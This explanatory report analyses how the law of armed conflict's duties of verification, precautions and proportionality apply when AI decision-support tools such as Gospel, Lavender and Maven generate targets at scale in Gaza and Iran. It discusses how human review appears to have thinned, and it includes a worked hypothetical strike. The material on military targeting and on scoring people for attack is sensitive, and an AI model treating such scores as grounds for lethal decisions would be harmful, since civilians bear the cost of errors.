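# Legal assessment of each attack when AI produces targets in large numbers

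## What the law requires before each attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the body of treaties and custom that limits how armed forces may fight. Before an attack, it requires the attacker to check that the target is lawful, look for ways to spare civilians, and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive. Armed forces now do some of this work with AI decision support, which is software that sorts data and suggests or ranks targets, while people decide whether to strike. Israel has used such software in Gaza since 2023, and the United States used it in Iran in 2026.

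The Iran campaign gives an idea of the numbers. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), puts the US strikes at 13,500 and writes that almost all of them had support from the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that analyses satellite, drone, radar and other intelligence data to identify potential targets. One Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab on 28 February. According to press reports in March, a preliminary US military investigation found the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated data. Amnesty International (2026) argued that the use of AI magnifies the risk of such failures. In September critics told a hearing in Washington that targeting with AI may outrun the people who are supposed to check it, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.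 If each of the 13,500 strikes was an attack in the legal sense, somebody owed each one an individual assessment, that is, a judgment on target status, precautions and proportionality made for that attack and no other. (Lawyers disagree about when several strikes count as one attack.)

### The rules and the unit they apply to

The main text is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so a soldier who returns fire is also attacking. Adding a name or a building to a target list is not an attack, but the duties that come before an attack fall on "those who plan or decide upon" it, so they apply to people who work on a target long before anyone fires.

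Distinction is the rule in article 48 that the parties may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to certain similar groups. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under article 52, a building is a military objective only if it meets two tests. By its nature, location, purpose or use it must "make an effective contribution to military action", and its destruction, capture or neutralization must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances ruling at the time. Because circumstances change, a building on a stored list of targets that met both tests in spring may fail them in autumn if the fighters have moved out.

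The legal status of most contested buildings in Gaza depends on two of the four criteria, purpose and use. Colonel John Merriam, a US Army lawyer, distinguishes them in *Inside IDF Targeting* (2023), a post on Articles of War, the blog of West Point's Lieber Institute. "Use" covers a civilian building that fighters are using now, and "purpose" covers one that they are going to use. Hamas has few ordinary bases and works from flats, houses and schools, so an attacker often has to establish what people are doing, or intend to do, inside a building that looks civilian from above.

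Even if a target passes all of this, the attack can still be unlawful. The proportionality rule in article 51 forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, reads "expected" as reasonably foreseeable, so a freak accident does not count against the attacker. Whether harm is excessive depends on the advantage, so two deaths can be excessive if the target offers very little military advantage. Article 51 also forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one.

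### The questions in order

Article 57 of the Protocol sets out what somebody must do before an attack to comply with these prohibitions. Paragraph 2 is easiest to read as a series of questions.

Planners must "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is a military objective and that it has no special protection, as a hospital does. A commander who has a plausible report and a drone free to check it must still check. The Minab strike shows how the duty applies to a mistake. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the strike a violation of the laws of war even if nobody meant to hit a school, because the US military "clearly" had not taken all feasible precautions. Amnesty International similarly said that relying on old intelligence that missed the school's long-standing civilian status would be a serious breach of the duty to verify. Both organisations were working from press accounts of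 a preliminary finding. Showing that the attacker broke the law requires evidence that better information was within practicable reach, as well as evidence that the data were old. This should not be hard to show for a school that had been there for years.

The attacker must take "all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack" to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. In practice, this is partly what Merriam calls weaponeering: changing the size of the munition or the angle of attack so that the strike achieves its military effect with less damage around it. The duty applies even when the expected civilian harm would be proportionate. A commander who could justify seven civilian deaths must still use a different fuse or attack at a later hour if doing so is feasible and would save five of them. Article 57 also requires the attacker to give effective advance warning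 of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit", and, where several objectives offer a similar military advantage, to choose the one that endangers civilians least.

Planners judge proportionality after they have chosen the weapon and time of the attack, by assessing whether the harm that those choices could not remove is excessive. If it is, they must not attack.

Under article 57(2)(b), an attack must be cancelled or suspended, even if it was approved earlier, once it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. Unlike the clause on planning, this one does not specify who must act. Lawyers commonly read it as covering both the crew or operator carrying out the strike and the headquarters that ordered it.

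### Feasibility and the reasonable commander

Much depends on the word "feasible", which the Protocol does not define. The usual definition comes from a later treaty, the 1996 protocol on mines and booby-traps, which describes feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Gillard, writing about attacks in general, points out that the rules on precautions and proportionality apply to all armies and all attacks, but that what counts as feasible, or as reasonably available information, varies. Some attacks follow a deliberate process with time for careful estimates, while others are decided in the heat of battle, and armies differ greatly in their capacity to collect and analyse information.

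Better tools can therefore raise the standard. Articles of War's *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot* argues that the meaning of "feasible" has changed with new ways of gathering information and combining data. If software can show an analyst last week's imagery of a building in seconds, it is hard to argue that looking at it was impracticable. But circumstances can also lower the standard. Merriam wrote in October 2023 that large-scale combat stretches time and resources to the limit, and he expected the scale of the Gaza war to raise the risk of mistaken targeting decisions. He treats this as part of the context in which to judge a commander. It is disputed whether that context includes haste that an army imposes on itself.

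Lawyers assess an attack from the standpoint of a reasonable military commander. Gisel explains in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, an account of a 2016 meeting of about 20 experts, that commanders decide on the information reasonably available to them from all sources at the time, and that nobody should judge them with hindsight. Twelve states, among them Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, made declarations on this point when they ratified the Protocol. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked, roughly, whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, would have expected excessive civilian casualties. Because the test requires the person to be well-informed and to make reasonable use of the information, it protects a commander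 who checked properly and was wrong, but not one who failed to check.

The reasonable commander has no formula for comparing things as different as lives and homes on one side and military gain on the other. An Israeli military manual that Gisel quotes calls the comparison "a question of degree". Gillard describes "excessive" as a wide standard but not an indeterminate one. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the interests of the civilian population should prevail where there is reason to hesitate.

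An attack can break these rules without anyone having committed a war crime. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker knew the harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. Gillard warns against reading those narrower terms into the Protocol. The absence of a prosecution is therefore little evidence that an attack was lawful.

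### Why the rules bind Israel and the United States

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. For these three countries, the relevant rules are those of customary law, which states follow because they regard them as binding and which apply whether or not a state has joined the treaty.

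Treaty and custom differ little on most of the rules that matter here. According to Merriam, Israel and the United States both hold that most of the Protocol's targeting rules reflect custom, in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. He reports that Israel accepts as custom the definition of a military objective, the two rules on doubt and the rule of proportionality. Both countries reject the Protocol's two provisions on environmental damage. Gillard notes that nobody seriously disputes that proportionality is custom, though some states outside the treaty do not class a disproportionate attack as an "indiscriminate" one. Merriam's account of the Israeli position rests on a 2015 visit that he and the law professor Michael Schmitt made at the invitation of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), during which they interviewed military lawyers and commanders. The account is good evidence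 of what the IDF regarded as the law, but not of how it has conducted strikes since October 2023, and Merriam declined to assess any of those strikes.

Israel treats every member of Hamas's military wing as a lawful target on the ground of membership alone. The ICRC holds that membership is enough only for those with a continuous combat function, and that others lose protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Israel and the United States both reject this view, and Merriam calls it "much-discredited". If software correctly identifies a man as a member of the military wing, Israel would consider him a lawful target, subject to precautions and proportionality. Under the ICRC's view, somebody would still have to find out what he does in the military wing before he could be treated as a target.

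### When there is doubt

Under article 50 of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 sets a similar rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, a school, or "a house or other dwelling". An attacker who is in doubt must presume that the enemy is not using such an object for military action.

The United States long denied that customary international law contained a presumption of civilian status, and the 2016 version of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual said so explicitly, as Lawfare recounts. Part of the reasoning, reproduced in Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, was that fighters who know the other side must presume them to be civilians have less reason to keep apart from civilians, which might put more civilians at risk. The Department reversed this position in July 2023. The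 revised Manual requires commanders to presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise, and the Department's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes this as a legal duty. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets.

Military lawyers disagreed about the change. *A Welcome Change to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, published in Articles of War, treats it as correcting a plain misstatement of law, and treats the presumption as the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgment. *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, also published there, objects from the perspective of a lawyer in the operations room. It argues that some doubt almost always exists, and that a lawyer who tells a commander to presume civilian status "in case of doubt" should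 be able to explain how much certainty would overcome the presumption.

The objection is fair, and nobody has really answered it. The Protocol contains no percentage. Israel applies a standard of reasonableness based on the information available, and Merriam stresses that this standard depends on context. The Debrief reported at the time that the revised US Manual leaves commanders free to act on a good-faith assessment of the information they have when time is short. A confidence score from an AI decision-support system therefore cannot settle the legal question by itself, because there is no legal threshold to compare it with. Somebody has to decide whether the remaining doubt is the kind that should stop a reasonable commander.

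### Minutes and lawyers

The law sets no minimum time for these checks, and the Protocol does not specify how many people must review a target. Two minutes may be enough for a tank firing from an open field, while two days may be too little for a block of flats. A short review is therefore evidence of a violation rather than a violation in itself, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the reviewer still needed to find out and could have found out.

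The law also does not require a lawyer to approve each strike. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make lawyers available, "when necessary", to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on applying the rules and on how to instruct the troops. The ICRC's study of customary law lists a similar duty for all states. Those who plan or decide on an attack remain responsible for it even if a lawyer has approved it.

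Some armed forces do more than article 82 requires. Merriam describes an Israeli system in which lawyers from the military's International Law Department review each target that planners propose. They determine whether it is a military objective and point out possible proportionality problems. In wartime, more specialists, including reservists, join them. An army that dropped this review for some class of targets would depart from its own procedure, but it would not breach article 82 as long as commanders could still reach a legal adviser when they needed one. It might well breach article 57 if nobody else took over the lawyers' checks.

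The Protocol dates from 1977 and has no provision on targeting software. Planners have to answer the same questions whether their information comes from an informant, a photograph or a ranked list on a screen.

### A house said to hold weapons

Suppose a program flags a house at the edge of a town because an armed group may be keeping rockets in the cellar. The program matched intercepted phone calls with a van that stops there at night. A family of six lives upstairs, and there are neighbours on both sides.

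A house is one of the treaty's examples, so it is presumed to be civilian. The van might be delivering flour rather than weapons. The planners should find out how old the intercepts are and whether anyone has looked at the house since. An hour of watching is feasible if a drone is free, but may not be if every drone is covering troops under fire. Even when no drone is available, if the commander still has real doubt about whether there are weapons in the house, the presumption stands and the house may not be attacked.

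Suppose the drone is available, and the operator sees men carrying rocket tubes into the house. The house is now a military objective because it is being used to store rockets, and destroying them before anyone fires them offers a definite military advantage. It remains a military objective only while both conditions hold. If the men empty the cellar the next night and don't plan to return, the house is a civilian home again.

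The planners then consider which weapon to use and when to attack. A small bomb with a delayed fuse might reach the cellar and leave the neighbouring houses standing. If they attack at eleven in the morning, the children will be at school. A telephone warning could get everyone out, but it could also give the group time to move the rockets. Whether circumstances permit a warning depends on how many rockets there are and how quickly the men could move them. If the group has a similar store in an orchard outside the town, and destroying either would give the same advantage, the planners must choose the orchard.

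The planners must then weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Rockets in a cellar are likely to explode when a bomb hits them, and because this is foreseeable, the estimate must include harm to the neighbours. Suppose the planners expect two civilian deaths in the morning and nine at night. Destroying forty rockets ready for launch at a city might justify the morning strike. No reasonable commander would accept nine deaths to destroy three old rifles, and probably none would accept two. With eight rockets of uncertain range, two competent commanders could reach different answers and both stay within the law.

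If the operator sees a dozen children walk into the yard while the aircraft is on its way, the estimate of civilian harm no longer holds. The crew must wait or turn back unless the attack would still be proportionate with the children there. An attack on most cellars would not be proportionate in that case.

Suppose instead that the bomb falls as planned and the cellar turns out to have been empty. If the planners had watched the men carry the tubes in that morning and had no sign that the tubes had left, the attack was a mistake but probably lawful. The answer is different if the planners' pictures were three weeks old and newer ones in the same system, showing the men clearing out the cellar, had not been opened.

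## How a target passes from software to strike

In the Israeli system, a program's suggestion about a house goes to an intelligence analyst, then to another intelligence officer, then to planners and lawyers, and finally to a commander who decides whether to strike. The IDF (2024) set out most of these steps in a June 2024 statement on its data tools, and updated the page on 19 October 2026. In *The Tyranny of Context*, Schmitt and Merriam (2015) describe an older version of the process, based on what Israeli commanders and legal advisers told and showed them in December 2014 and February 2015. That was years before the IDF used either of its two best-known targeting programs in an operation. Intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists give a different account of how the process worked in the autumn of 2023.

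### What goes into the programs and what comes out

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with objects, using intelligence that analysts have already collected, assessed and sorted. In *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024), Schmitt presumes that this includes satellite images, drone footage, phone intercepts and reports from informants and troops. The program compares these sources and suggests that an analyst examine a particular building or site more closely because it may be linked to an armed group. Analysts can apparently open the raw intelligence behind a suggestion. Schmitt had no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses its programs, and relied on the IDF's explanations, press reports and his own experience of targeting.

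Software may suggest a building as a target because of who lives there. In +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation based on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, sources said that Gospel recommends attacks on private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad live. Whether the target is the house or the man matters legally. Merriam and Schmitt (2015) explain in *Israeli Targeting* that planners must count damage to the building as incidental harm if they are aiming at fighters inside, but not if the building is itself the military objective. Israeli lawyers also told them that the IDF usually warns the occupants only when the building is the target, since a warning would let a wanted man escape. A family living above a rocket store may therefore get a phone call, while a fighter's family probably won't.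 Planners must weigh the expected harm to the family in both cases.

The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects information from different intelligence sources about members of armed groups in Gaza. In an example Schmitt gives in Articles of War, an analyst with an intercepted call about a future rocket attack queries the database about the phone's owner and gets every data point collected on him. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of accounts from journalists' sources, Lavender also gives people a score from 1 to 100, based on inputs that include photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social media. A higher score means the program rates the person as more likely to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch, relying on press reports, says officers set the score above which they can mark someone as a target.

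Human Rights Watch thinks that Lavender learns to score people through positive-unlabelled learning. Its programmers supply the records of people whom the army already links to an armed group, and those of a much larger population about whom it has reached no conclusion. The program looks for features that the known suspects share, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble those suspects. Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, described a very similar machine in a 2021 book. The features he mentioned include being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. A high score therefore measures a man's resemblance to known suspects, but under the law as Israel reads it, what matters is whether he belongs to Hamas's military wing.

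Neither program indicates when to launch a strike. When the target is a person, a separate tool called "Where's Daddy?" provides part of that information. It uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when someone they have marked as a target enters a particular place, often the family home, according to press reports. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details.

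The US military's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have computer-vision programs pick out objects in drone video. The system now combines such video with satellite, radar and other data. Users see potential targets on a shared map and can send them to strike planners. Hudson's finding that Maven supported almost all US strikes on Iran does not specify what that support was. The program may have found a previously unknown launcher, or it may have displayed an air base that American planners had listed for decades. The risk of misidentification differs greatly between these cases.

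### The analyst and the second officer

Suppose Gospel has suggested the house with the cellar. The analyst sees the suggestion and the intelligence behind it, and must decide whether the house is a military objective under the principle of distinction. The IDF requires analysts to follow a standard operating procedure of its Intelligence Directorate, which repeats the treaty's definition of a military objective. Under this procedure, the analyst may not rely on the suggestion alone, and must examine its basis and check other sources where they are relevant. If the suggested target is a person, the analyst must establish that the person belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities, and an entry in Lavender is not enough to establish this.

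The procedure is not public, but Israeli officers told Schmitt and Merriam about some of the evidence it required at the time of their research. They said the IDF needed several sources to verify a target unless its troops were under fire. Classified regulations set the number and type of sources for each category of target. An order for a particular operation could change these standards, including by lowering them, if the officer who had approved them or a superior agreed, but the officers said this rarely happened.

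An authorised intelligence officer then reviews the analyst's file, answers the same question again, and has to approve the finding. This second review helps catch errors by a careless or overeager analyst, but it is less useful against bad data. Both people may be reading the same intercepts in the same system, so if somebody misidentified a van driver two years ago, both will repeat the mistake.

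After this approval, the IDF calls the house a target, but nobody has yet decided to attack it. The house goes either into the target bank, a stored list of researched targets, or directly to the planners. The IDF stresses that the officers who identify targets do not decide on strikes.

### The planners and the estimate

Schmitt, writing in Articles of War, says the target next goes to a mission planning cell of operators, planners, intelligence analysts and legal advisers. They already know what the house is thought to contain, but they still need to know who lives in it, how it is built, what stands next to it, and how long the rockets will stay there. Their legal task is to take precautions in attack, which means deciding which weapon to use, from which direction, at what hour, and after what warning.

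Schmitt and Merriam found this work elaborate. Engineers worked with munitions experts and pilots to predict how a structure would fail. The IDF had warheads with less explosive for use in towns, and others that broke into lighter fragments to reduce how far they flew. Planners also marked "dead space" near a target, such as an abandoned building or an open hollow, where the crew could steer a guided missile if civilians appeared after its release.

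The planners' choices affect the estimate of civilian harm, which the commander needs to judge proportionality. Five sources told +972 Magazine that the target file for an attack on a private home lists the expected number of civilian deaths under the heading "collateral damage". Accounts differ on who or what produces this number. Schmitt writes that neither Gospel nor Lavender produces such estimates. +972 Magazine reports that automated systems like Gospel help officers calculate potential casualties. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a mid-2024 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Noah Sylvia understood the IDF itself to claim that its models generate the estimates. Some of the confusion may come from a separate program. Israeli officers showed reporters a map of Gaza in 620 sections, coloured by how many residents had left according to phone data, and said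 it informed the choice of weapons.

### The lawyers

In the Israeli process, legal advice begins before a target reaches the planning cell. The International Law Department reviewed proposed targets before they entered the target bank. In the system Schmitt and Merriam saw, its lawyers worked through a detailed checklist and gave each target one of three marks.

"Approved" meant that the target was a military objective and that the force could strike it, subject to proportionality and precautions. "Conditional" meant that the target was a military objective but that the force had to meet some condition first, such as waiting until night to attack a bridge that civilians used, or waiting until the residents had left to attack a building among homes. "Not Approved" meant either that the lawyers had too little information to conclude that a target, such as a home, was in military use, or that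 they expected excessive civilian harm however and whenever the force attacked. Commanders could not attack such a target over the lawyers' objection.

The house with the cellar could receive any of these marks. If the only evidence is the intercepts and the van, the lawyers should mark it Not Approved. Once the drone operator has seen the rocket tubes go in, the obvious mark is Conditional, with the condition that the strike happen while the children are at school. If the family moves away for good and the neighbours leave too, the lawyers might change it to Approved. A target can wait in the bank for a long time, so the facts behind its mark can go out of date.

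Israeli military lawyers had unusual power. The Military Advocate General, who heads them, gave legal decisions that bound the IDF, and on such questions he answered only to the Attorney General. Lawyers reported to him rather than to the commanders they advised. A commander who disagreed could take the dispute up the chain, but had to accept the result. American commanders may overrule their lawyers at their own risk, and the lawyers usually belong to the unit that carries out or oversees the strikes. Schmitt and Merriam saw merit in both arrangements, because Israeli lawyers were under less pressure to tell commanders what they wanted to hear, and American lawyers, as members of the team, were more likely to hear what commanders were thinking.

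The IDF's legal corps had about 1,000 lawyers, of whom roughly 300 were on active duty and several dozen advised on targeting in wartime. According to IDF figures cited by +972 Magazine, Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, which is more than 400 a day. Based on this volume, RUSI considers it unlikely that a lawyer rigorously examined every strike, and suggests that legal advice may have been reduced to a yes or no on whether the predicted deaths fell within an acceptable rate. Lawyers could have reviewed some of the targets in the years before the war, and the IDF may have called up many more reservists than in 2014. But neither possibility helps much with a target that analysts first identified in the third week of fighting, when lawyers had to review it alongside their other work.

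### The commander and the last check

A commander decides whether to strike. He sees the intelligence, the plan, the estimate and the lawyers' view, and must judge whether the strike would be proportionate. The IDF writes that its procedures require an individual assessment for each strike and do not permit strikes "on a category basis". In 2014, a small group of very senior officers in the air force's operations centre generally made the decision for air strikes. They told Schmitt and Merriam that they often rejected clearly lawful strikes because of how the pictures would look abroad or for other policy reasons.

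When a strike is ordered on a target in the bank, the force checks the target again. It uses drones or other sensors to confirm where the target is and whether it is still a military objective. Staff repeat the proportionality review, since the military advantage may have shrunk or a family may have moved in. If important new intelligence arrives, all the officers involved, including the lawyer, must reassess the target. These checks put into practice the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. They are meant for cases like Minab, because a school with pupils in its yard looks different from what an old database entry describes.

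The pilot can abort the strike, and Israeli trainers stress this responsibility. But the officers interviewed for the study pointed out that the operations centre often has a better view, with steady drone pictures and every other source at hand. A pilot who sees nothing suspicious may rely on the centre's judgment. In practice, then, the last person able to stop the bomb often sees little beyond what colleagues have sent to the cockpit.

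The 2015 study is the most detailed outside account of these steps, but the IDF chose what to show the two lawyers who wrote it and was reluctant to reveal its exact decision procedures. The lawyers therefore grouped a ten-step process into four broad stages, and they did not examine any strike. They ended by writing that it "remains to be seen" which parts of the system would survive the next war. At least one part has since changed. The IDF used to fire a small munition at a roof to make people leave before the main strike, but in 2023 the air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, told reporters that it no longer did so "where there is an enemy", according to +972 Magazine.

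### Where the accounts conflict

Accounts differ most sharply on the analyst's role. The IDF says it requires an independent human examination of every target that Gospel or Lavender proposes. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes the journalist Yuval Abraham's report that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. According to that report, officers did not have to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen a name or look at the raw intelligence, and some spent about 20 seconds on each name. If the report is right, a single general approval replaced the analyst's judgment on thousands of individual men.

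The two accounts differ partly because one describes regulations and the other describes practice. Soldiers under pressure ignore regulations in every army, but Abraham's sources allege that superiors approved the practice. The IDF's public description of its standing procedure cannot rule this out, because an order for a particular operation at one time could change the verification standards. The orders of October 2023 would settle the matter, but they are not public.

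Sources also disagree about what Lavender is. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called it "simply a database" and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. Human Rights Watch found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. The organisation believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology, but could not prove the link. Either way, the denial is hard to reconcile with the presentation, because rating people by their suspected ties to a militant group is a form of prediction. The word "database" could still be accurate, since a database can include a column of scores.

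The IDF's later account of Gospel seems inconsistent with its earlier ones. On 2 November 2023 its spokesperson said, in a statement quoted by +972 Magazine, that the system uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, described the Targets Administrative Division, a unit of several hundred soldiers set up in 2019, as a machine that had generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war. In June 2024 the IDF wrote that its tools cannot "generate targets on their own". These statements are easiest to reconcile if officers had been using the word "target" for what the IDF now calls a suggestion. If that was more than loose wording, it is worrying, because the analyst's whole task is to find out whether a suggestion is a target. One soldier from the division told the magazine that the staff worked from a checklist and felt that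 superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

Sariel's book gives some idea of what the designers wanted. Abraham's *Lavender* reports that Sariel argued a machine able to produce thousands of potential targets would relieve a human bottleneck in both finding new targets and approving them. The IDF now says the machines have a role only in finding targets.

This evidence is too weak to show how officers handled a typical target. The journalists' sources are anonymous, and the IDF has not let outsiders examine its systems. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the military used each tool, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

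### Planned targets and targets that arise in the fighting

Everything described so far applies fully only to planned targets, which a force identifies before it needs to strike them. Analysts, planners and lawyers can spend days on such a target and return to it later. Dynamic targets, which the IDF calls time-critical targets, appear during the fighting, as when a rocket crew rolls out a launcher or a sniper opens fire from a window. The legal questions are the same, but less is feasible in the time available, and fewer people help answer them.

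At the Gaza Division's headquarters, Schmitt and Merriam saw the "attack cells" that handle these targets for the ground forces. A field-grade officer (roughly a major or colonel) commands each cell, which includes a targeting officer, intelligence officers and weapons experts. A division can run several cells at once, each assigned its own area or type of enemy. The commander can order a strike himself if it falls within the cell's rules. Other strikes are referred to someone higher in the chain of command who has a legal adviser. The IDF had also listed more than 2,000 sensitive sites in Gaza, such as mosques, that were closed to attack or required special caution or higher approval.

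The cells had no lawyers. Military lawyers helped write the rules and advised the division commander, but they generally did not take part in individual strikes by ground forces. The authors found this "curious", since the facts are least clear and time is shortest in dynamic targeting. They noted that an American targeting cell always includes a legal adviser. When a strike moves from planned to dynamic targeting in the Israeli system, it can therefore go ahead without a lawyer taking part and with most of the time for assessing it gone.

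Such moves were already common before AI. Former Israeli military lawyers recalled conflicts in which the force used up most of its planned targets within days and then struck almost only targets that emerged during the fighting. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force, making 100 to 200 attacks a day, ran out of worthwhile targets after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. Kochavi recalled years in which the army produced 50 targets in Gaza. By 2021 software was helping to add targets every day, but the sources' account implies that the air force still struck them faster than they were added.

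A program that suggests new targets every day keeps adding to the target bank during the war. The army has always added some planned targets in a hurry once fighting starts, but software makes this a main source of targets rather than a supplement. Each resulting target has a file, an estimate and a place in the bank, like any planned target. But its reviewers work at the speed of the fighting, because they started only after the war began and more suggestions will arrive the next day.

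Tracking people by phone has a similar effect. An analyst may establish on Monday that a man belongs to Hamas's military wing, and a commander may agree in principle to kill him. On Thursday night an alert shows that his phone has entered a block of flats. The force then has to find out whether he is carrying the phone, who else is in the building and whether a smaller bomb would do, all before he leaves. It had time to decide his status, but it must now assess precautions and proportionality quickly. RUSI notes that rules of engagement are often looser for strikes of this sort and that planners have less time to estimate civilian deaths.

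The shift to dynamic strikes has causes besides software. According to RUSI, the IDF apparently turned to them as it ran out of banked targets, which had also happened in wars before it used Gospel. Schmitt also points out in Articles of War that troops taking fire from a building do not need software to identify it as a military objective.

In 2023 the senior officer in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post, as +972 Magazine reports, that AI had for the first time let the military generate targets faster than it attacks them. A force with such a backlog could watch a doubtful house for another day and strike one that its analysts and lawyers have finished reviewing, without reducing the number of attacks. If it strikes the doubtful house anyway, it will have trouble arguing that a longer look was not feasible, unless something about that house gave it a reason not to wait, such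 as rockets that the group was about to fire.

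## How much time each target gets

The time people can spend on a target depends on how many targets there are and how many people share the work. Armed forces often announce the number of targets but rarely the number of people. Tempo (the number of targets processed or struck in a given time) is therefore fairly well documented for Gaza and Iran, but review time (the working time people spend examining one target before somebody approves it) is not.

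The published numbers also measure different things. Some are counts of target nominations, which are proposals to consider a person or object for attack. Others are counts of targets that officers have approved or that a force has hit. If a program nominates 1,000 buildings, officers approve 100 and pilots bomb 50, any of the three numbers could appear in a headline as the number of "targets".

### Volumes in Gaza

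The best-known figure comes from a June 2023 Ynet interview, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, in which Kochavi recalled 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war. He compared this with an earlier output of 50 a year and said the IDF attacked half of the new targets.

Kochavi credited the 100 targets a day to the whole targeting division and did not name Gospel, though writers often credit Gospel. The program's share was probably much smaller. Israel said it struck 1,500 targets in 2021, and about 200 of them came from Gospel, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), a report for the US broadcaster NPR. Over an 11-day war, those 200 average roughly 18 a day.

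Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting, gave Brumfiel a similar estimate of around 200 suggestions in 10 to 12 days. He estimated that without the software, a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, or 60 to 120 officer-days per target. Presumably most of that time went into finding the target rather than judging it, so the figure doesn't measure review time, but it does show how much work the software was meant to replace.

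The numbers after October 2023 were far larger. In early November the IDF said it had struck over 12,000 targets and identified "thousands" more, Business Insider reported. The IDF's *Operational Update* (2023) put the total at more than 15,000 by 10 November, and Brumfiel put it at more than 22,000 by mid-December, or about 320 a day since the war began. These totals combine targets struck by air, naval and ground forces. Infantry found some of them on the spot, and outsiders do not know how many a program first suggested.

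The 37,000 figure for Lavender is a count of names, not strikes. It comes from four of the intelligence officers quoted in Abraham's *Lavender*, which +972 Magazine published on 3 April 2024. One of them, a senior officer called B., said that 37,000 was the peak and that the total changed with the score the army required. He said the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it was short of targets. The IDF denied that any such kill list existed. Nobody has published how many people on the list officers approved as targets or how many the army attacked, though B. spoke of killing "thousands".

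Schmitt, in Articles of War, puts Hamas's military wing at 30,000 to 40,000 members when the war began, so the list at its peak had about as many names as the wing had members. Abraham's sources attribute the list's length to a policy decision. In earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and its list held a few dozen names. After 7 October it decided to extend this practice to every member of the military wing, whatever his rank. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked junior members, so the army turned to software to find them, which made the policy practicable.

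### Volumes in Iran

The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes this as ten times what the military could process before it had Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. "Selected" could mean that the targets were approved or only nominated.

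A firmer number comes from a sworn statement made in June 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He said that with Maven's help US forces had used more than 2,000 munitions against "2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", as quoted in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. That is 500 targets attacked per day. Air Force Times took the 96 hours to be the first four days of the war, but the quoted sentence does not specify the days. Stanley was supporting the Justice Department in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The department wanted to show that xAI's chatbot, Grok, mattered to military operations, so Stanley had a reason to choose an impressive example.

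Over a longer period, the official totals average about 450 targets struck a day up to 10 March and about 330 a day across all 39 days. A Pentagon briefing on 10 March, reproduced by Small Wars Journal (2026), gave a total of more than 5,000. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reported more than 11,000 by 28 March in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and more than 13,000 in its 6 April edition. General Caine repeated the last figure on 8 April and said that it covered 39 days (The Washington Times, 2026).

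Hudson gives a slightly higher total of 13,500, but the Reuters article he links for it is dated 20 March, before the official count had reached 11,000, so "more than 13,000" is the safer figure. That figure leaves out later fighting. US forces struck Iran again on 9 June, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Report 20260612A* (2026), and on 26 June, according to its *Report 20260629A* (2026).

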